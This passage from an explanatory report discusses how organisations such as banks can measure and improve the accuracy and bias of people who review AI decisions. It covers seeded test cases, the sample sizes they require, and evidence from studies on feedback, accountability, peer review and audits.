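The method is more promising if people work separately. Hanada and Futami tried it on photographs that three people had each classified. Using only those people's answers, they measured how far off an AI's stated probabilities were, and got nearly the same result as with the reference answers. A bank could have three officers decide a sample of files without seeing the AI's output or each other's decisions. But that would measure how well they decide alone, and an officer who decides well alone may still defer to the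 AI.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the mistakes that reviewers share. They studied only AI judges, but the advice seems right for human reviewers too, since a few files with known answers would have exposed the two followers in the example.

### How many cases it takes

Seeded cases have known answers, but each reviewer sees few of them. If a reviewer gets 5 out of 100 seeded cases wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true error rate runs from about 2 to 11 percent, so they could be excellent or rather poor. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the interval narrows to about 4 to 6.5 percent.

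Pass marks are unfair when the test is small, because chance can decide who passes. If reviewers must catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 92 percent of errors overall will fail about one time in five, and one who catches 85 percent will pass about one time in five.

Comparing an officer's errors on two groups of applicants takes far more cases. Suppose an officer errs on 10 percent of women's files and 5 percent of men's. The bank wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this (80 percent "power") with a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of unbiased officers. The number of cases it needs in each group is roughly

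7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-flag rate. This gives 432, and a slightly more exact formula gives 435. So the bank needs about 870 files with known answers for a single officer. If the officer handles 100 files a week and one in 50 is seeded, that will take more than eight years.

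Forty officers together would reach 870 seeded cases in eleven weeks, so a bank can find out fairly quickly whether its officers as a group are biased, even though it can't tell which of them are. The seeded files should differ from one officer to the next, because forty decisions about one file are much weaker evidence than forty decisions about forty files. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79 percent of their samples of 100 cases when they counted every AI judge's vote separately, but in 52 percent when they counted each case once.

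Some fairness checks ignore sample size. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which an AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which would count as unfair under the AI provider's standard. But if every candidate had the same 35 percent chance of an interview, the numbers of women and men picked would still differ about four times in five.

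### Testing two hundred reviewers

Suppose a bank tests 200 officers for bias, and none of them is biased. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of unbiased officers will flag about ten of them by chance. If the bank disciplines those ten, it will punish people who aren't biased.

Suppose ten of the 200 officers are biased. With 435 cases per group for each officer, the test will flag about eight of them, along with nine or ten of the 190 who are unbiased. With 100 cases per group, it will flag about three of the biased officers and still flag nine or ten unbiased ones, so roughly three in four flags will be wrong. A flag should therefore lead to more testing rather than a penalty.

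To keep the chance of even one false flag among 200 unbiased officers at about 5 percent, the bank could test each officer at the much stricter level of 0.025 percent, which is 5 percent divided by 200. It would then need about 1,100 cases per group instead of 435.

Partial pooling makes better use of limited data. Each officer's estimate becomes a weighted average of their own result and the average of all officers. The weight on the officer's own result is

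(spread of true rates)² / [(spread of true rates)² + (standard error)²]

The spread is how much officers really differ from each other, and the standard error is how much one officer's result varies by chance. Suppose officers err on 5 percent of cases on average, and their true error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. These officers all had an observed error rate of 10 percent:

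| Errors and seeded cases | Weight on the officer's own result | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 14% | 5.7% |
| 10 in 100 | 46% | 7.3% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 89% | 9.5% |

The bank can apply the same formula to the gap between an officer's error rates for two groups. Suppose true gaps average zero across the staff and have a standard deviation of 2 points. If an officer's error rates differ by 5 points, based on 100 cases in each group, the estimated gap is only about 1 point. This makes unbiased officers less likely to look biased by chance, but it also understates the bias of the few who are badly biased until the bank has enough data. Because the formula pulls every officer's estimate towards the average, it can't show whether the average officer is biased.

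### Why unequal override rates don't prove bias

Override rates are available for every file, but a difference in those rates between groups does not prove that a reviewer favours one group, because the AI may make more mistakes about that group. Suppose an officer overturns 20 percent of the AI's refusals for men and 8 percent for women. If 25 percent of the refusals for men were wrong and 10 percent of those for women were, the officer may have caught 80 percent of the mistakes in both groups.

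Equal override rates can hide bias in the same way. Suppose the AI is biased against women, and 30 of every 100 women it refuses should have had a loan, compared with 10 of every 100 men. An officer who correctly overturns eight of every 100 refusals in each group catches 80 percent of the mistakes about men and 27 percent of those about women.

Another test compares how often approved applicants default. If the women an officer approved default less often than the men, the officer may have held women to a stricter standard. But average default rates depend on who applied as well as on the officer's standard. For example, an officer might apply the same 10 percent risk limit to everyone. If half of the approved men have a risk of 1 percent and half have 9 percent, while all the approved women have 9 percent, the men will default 5 percent of the time and the women 9 percent.

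A more direct test is to seed two versions of the same file that differ only in the applicant's name and sex, and send each version to different officers at random. The bank doesn't need to know the correct decision, because it should be the same for both. The test still needs hundreds of files to detect a modest gap, and it can't detect bias that works through something else in the file, such as a career break or an address. To find that kind of bias, someone has to read the overrides and the officers' reasons for them.

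## Does auditing reviewers reduce their errors?

Auditing usually makes people a little better at their work, but one large audit ran for nearly 15 years with no detectable effect on the errors it was meant to prevent. The effect depends largely on what an organisation does with the results. For example, a bank that has measured its loan officers can tell them their scores, make them answer for their decisions, have them check each other's work, or change who does the reviewing.

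### Telling reviewers how they did

Most of the evidence on feedback comes from medicine. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often a doctor or nurse follows recommended practice, then shows them the result. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

In the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points. About a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of more than 8.6 points. When the researchers gave larger studies more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. More than half of the groups in the trials also received some teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the teaching.

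Gains tended to be larger when people started from a low level. They were also larger when the feedback:

- covered the person's own work instead of their team's;
- compared them with top performers or a benchmark, not with the average;
- involved a respected colleague they already knew;
- included a conversation as well as a written report;
- came with a specific plan for improvement.

This list is tentative because it comes mostly from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. The previous Cochrane review covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. In that review, feedback worked better when people received it more than once, but in the new one, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains.

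Feedback has to cover both missed errors and wrong overrides, because an increase in wrong overrides can offset the benefit of catching more errors. In the earlier example, the AI got 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the officer caught 60 percent of those errors. If feedback raised that by six points, to 66 percent, the officer would catch 330 errors instead of 300. But if the officer also began to wrongly override 2.3 percent of the correct decisions instead of 2 percent, the bank would lose nearly all of the gain.

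Feedback may also have less effect on reviewers than on the doctors in the medical trials, because a loan officer can't notice more errors just by deciding to. Most of those trials tried to change which drugs doctors prescribed or which tests they ordered, and doctors can change those by choice. An officer who is told "you missed 40 percent" has little to act on. Feedback such as "you accepted six files in which the AI counted a redundancy payment as salary" is more useful because the officer learns what to look for.

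### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

An organisation can also make reviewers accountable, meaning they may have to justify their decisions. Cymek's participants monitored an automated system more carefully when they expected feedback on their own performance. Other experiments have tested accountability more directly.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published another experiment with students in a flight simulator. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who weren't accountable for anything. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded, or how well they kept a symbol on its target, did not reduce this bias.

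*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Those with a less reliable automated aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may already feel as responsible as an experimenter can make them feel, in which case telling them they are accountable for a decision will add little.

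Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the decision was made. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

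A bank could easily fail to meet these conditions. If a manager praises the AI at every staff meeting, officers know that agreeing with it is safe. If the bank asks officers in March to explain approvals from January without having warned them, they will look for reasons why the approvals were right. The bank would do better to tell officers beforehand that an auditor with no stake in the AI may ask them to explain their decision on any file.

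### Judging the process or the outcome

Outcome accountability means judging people by whether they turned out to be right, and process accountability means judging them by how they decided. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out the arguments for using each with intelligence analysts.

The main argument for judging how people make decisions, rather than how those decisions turn out, is that outcomes depend partly on luck. Even a sound loan can go bad. People who expect to be blamed for bad luck may go along with the majority, reasoning that they can't all be fired, or keep defending a forecast that has failed.

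But in a process check, an officer can tick "read the whole file" and "considered other explanations" without doing either, and may put more effort into looking thorough than into the decision. Judging outcomes also protects an officer who departs from the usual procedure and turns out to be right. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note blind spots in the research that favours judging the process.

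Tetlock and Mellers point out that organisations can judge both accuracy and reasoning. A bank could judge an officer's accuracy with seeded cases, where luck with the borrower doesn't affect the result, and read a few of the officer's real files to judge the reasoning. Intelligence agencies mostly lack this option.

Accountability can also change which errors people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers explain that when the evidence is ambiguous, some errors are unavoidable no matter how much pressure people face. Pressure may then only change how much evidence a person wants before raising an alarm. If an audit makes officers catch more of the AI's errors, the bank should check whether they also override more of the AI's correct decisions.

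### An audit that didn't reduce reversals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals about disability pay and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review" by a team of full-time lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court overturned.

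Because decisions were selected for quality review at random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare the reviewed decisions with the rest, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board, and the estimates were precise enough that a shortage of data can't explain the result.

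The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). But SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, written by two of the researchers, reports that the quality team found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time.

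Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design, and they conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used it to reassure Congress. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress. If the team had applied the court's stricter standard, it could have corrected more decisions, but the Board would have looked worse. David Ames, who used to run the quality review office, said that its talented lawyers were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

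The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Board still had some of these problems. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress how the review worked by then:

1. A lawyer on the quality team checks a randomly selected draft for errors that the Board considers "undebatable".
2. Most of the team's lawyers and their chief must agree that something is an error before it counts.
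3. The team tells the judge, who is free to ignore the advice.
4. Nobody monitors whether the judge corrects the error before the decision goes out.

In fiscal year 2022, the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent for appeals under its newer rules. Between 2019 and 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed to it.

These two figures can't be compared directly. Veterans appeal decisions they think are wrong, so appealed cases should contain more errors than average. The court usually sends a case back because the Board hasn't explained its decision well enough, and lawyers for both sides have often agreed to the return. The Board says the court rarely reverses the result, so we can't infer that 80 percent of these veterans should have won. But a team whose job was to prevent such returns should have been looking for the faults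 that caused them.

The audit was also too small to fix many errors directly. In the 2022 fiscal year, the team found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts it checked under the newer rules. The Board decided 23,529 appeals under those rules, so at that rate about 1,900 would have contained an error. Even if judges had corrected all 144, more than nine in ten of the faulty decisions would have gone out unchanged. A small audit can prevent many errors only if people learn from it and make fewer errors in the cases it doesn't cover.

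The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases can't rule out that kind of learning, because all the judges knew that their drafts might be selected. But the court kept sending back a high share of cases, which gives little reason to think that the judges would have made even more errors without the programme.

A bank that reports its officers' accuracy to a regulator has the same conflict of interest as the Board. The bank could reduce the conflict by having someone outside the lending department decide what counts as an error, and by checking the audit against successful appeals. If customers keep winning appeals on files that the audit passed, the audit is too lenient.

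### Food inspectors who checked each other

Ho had much better results with peer review. In a trial that began in 2014, the health department for Seattle and surrounding King County randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to review each other's work. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately, then discussed their differences. The group also met weekly to discuss the rules that caused the most disagreement, and the department used these meetings to develop guidance and training.

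The two inspectors disagreed in about 60 percent of the joint inspections. In one restaurant, both saw a Caesar dressing made with raw eggs but disagreed about whether it was a violation.

Ho compared more than 28,000 ordinary inspections by the two halves of the staff to find out whether peer review changed how inspectors worked on their own. Inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent.

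The inspectors had several advantages over the Board's judges. They formed their own opinions before hearing a colleague's, and had to discuss disagreements instead of receiving a memo they could ignore. They also picked up practical skills. Three said they had learned from an experienced colleague who routinely asked delis to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks clean can be dirty inside. The Board doesn't study whether its judges decide consistently, and it disagreed with GAO's recommendation to do so.

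Nobody had a list of the actual violations, so the trial can't show directly that inspectors made fewer errors. Lenient inspectors may have started noticing real hazards or writing up trivial ones. The trial also combined joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance, and it's unclear which mattered most.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors still varied a good deal after the trial. The department nevertheless made peer review permanent for all inspectors, held every month or two.

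A bank could copy this cheaply by having pairs of officers independently decide the same 20 files once a month and then discuss the ones on which they differ. This should reduce noise and expose unclear rules. Including some files with known answers would help catch mistakes that all the officers share.

### Telling people about their own bias

The best-known evidence that publicity can reduce bias comes from professional basketball. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that NBA referees called more fouls against players when the refereeing crew was of a different race. The finding received wide media coverage in May 2007.

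Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers later found that the bias had continued in the seasons between the end of the original data and the coverage, then disappeared after the coverage. League officials told them that they hadn't discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The researchers therefore think the referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

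The study had no comparison group of referees who didn't hear the news, so something else may have contributed. Two months after the coverage, a scandal broke over referee Tim Donaghy's betting on games, and the league's referees came under much closer scrutiny. Referees also work on television, whereas a loan officer who refuses too many women does so in private and may feel less pressure to change.

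The finding was about referees as a group, and they responded to it without needing personal scores. This is encouraging for banks, which can measure bias across a whole office much sooner than in a single officer.

Feedback on a person's own bias may still matter for the most biased people. In two experiments published in 2024, Alberto Alesina, Michela Carlana, Eliana La Ferrara and Paolo Pinotti tested how quickly Italian schoolteachers associated immigrants with good or bad qualities. In the first, teachers who learned their own score before grading narrowed the gap in grades between immigrant and native pupils. In the second, a general message about bias worked about as well on average, but teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded only to their own score.

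Comparable trials with judges, loan officers or content moderators are hard to find. Telling loan officers about a disparity could lead some to overcorrect, for example by approving doubtful applications from women to reduce it. A bank could guard against this by showing officers specific applications from women that they had wrongly refused, along with the overall gap.

### Choosing better reviewers

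If some people are much better than others at finding errors, choosing those people as reviewers may help more than training everyone. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found large differences in accuracy among staff at the Sydney passport office. In one test, 30 officers compared students in person with a photo ID that showed either the student or someone else. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones.

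The real job is harder in some ways, because the valid photos in the study were only days old and the researchers picked each lookalike from a small and varied group of students. Across three tests, some officers got everything right, while a significant proportion scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50 percent.

The officers in the study had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but those with longer service did no better. Nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, yet as a group they scored no better than the general public on a standard test. White and colleagues note that passport officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right, which may be why they improve so little with experience.

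Other research suggests that people's scores on face-matching tests are fairly stable, so White and colleagues argue that choosing staff by ability would bring an immediate and sizeable benefit. They didn't test this by hiring anyone, but their data allow a rough estimate. Scores on the standard test of 40 face pairs correlated at 0.43 with how well officers spotted wrong photos at their desks. This implies that the top-scoring half of staff would be about a third of a standard deviation better than average at spotting a wrong photo. A longer test would probably predict performance better, but the standard test didn't predict how well officers recognised valid photos.

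Nobody knows how much loan officers differ in their ability to catch an AI's errors. A bank could measure this by adding files with known AI errors to the ones its officers review. But it should be slow to remove people for low scores, because a short test will wrongly flag some good reviewers. Removing reviewers without replacing them would also leave the others with more files to check.

Changing who may override the AI is a milder form of selection. In the study of bail judges, 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. An organisation that could reliably identify such people could let them override the AI alone and ask everyone else to get a second opinion first.

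### How audits can make reviewers worse

People who know how they are measured may try to raise their scores instead of doing better work. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, and this cost the company money.

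Seattle's food inspectors also seem to have changed what they recorded once restaurants had to display ratings based on their inspections. King County began requiring this after the peer review trial, and inspectors then cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. Yet separate inspectors, who visited without giving restaurants a report, found no appreciable change in risky food handling. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors more reluctant to record violations.

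Override rates are especially easy to game. If a bank questions every officer who overrides more often than average, officers will learn to agree with the AI. If it sets a minimum instead, officers who are short of it can override the AI on borderline files to make up the number. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, reports that accountability can lead people to emphasise information that is acceptable to those they answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Officers who answer to the team that bought the AI may feel similar pressure.

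Reviewers may also try to protect themselves from blame. A loan officer who is blamed for defaults, but never for refusing a good customer, has a reason to override any approval that looks slightly risky. A benefits official may let doubtful fraud flags stand because newspapers might report a missed fraud but probably won't report an innocent claimant's lost payments.

Speed targets can undo whatever an audit achieves. Judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, which allows 80 to 96 minutes per case in a 40-hour week. A typical case involved thousands of pages. The Board decided 62 percent more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94 percent accuracy, according to SIEPR. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." If a bank tracks both files per hour and errors but bases pay only on files per hour, its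 officers have reason to favor speed over accuracy.

### Reviewers of AI decisions

As of December 2026, few published studies track people who review AI outputs in their jobs, tell them their error rates and measure whether they improve. The students in simulators had the most similar task, while the doctors, judges and food inspectors did real work but weren't checking an AI. Feedback could work better for AI reviewers than it does for doctors, since a seeded case can show a reviewer a mistake within seconds. It could also work worse, because an AI's errors are rare and change whenever the developer updates the system.

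A bank with 40 officers could test whether audit feedback reduces errors. It could randomly choose 20 to receive feedback on their seeded cases, with an explanation of each error, and test the other 20 without telling them their results. It would then compare the two groups on new cases, counting both misses and wrongful overrides. For a good chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 66 percent in the share of errors caught, the bank would need about 1,000 seeded errors in each group, or one per officer per week for a year, and more if officers differ a lot in ability.
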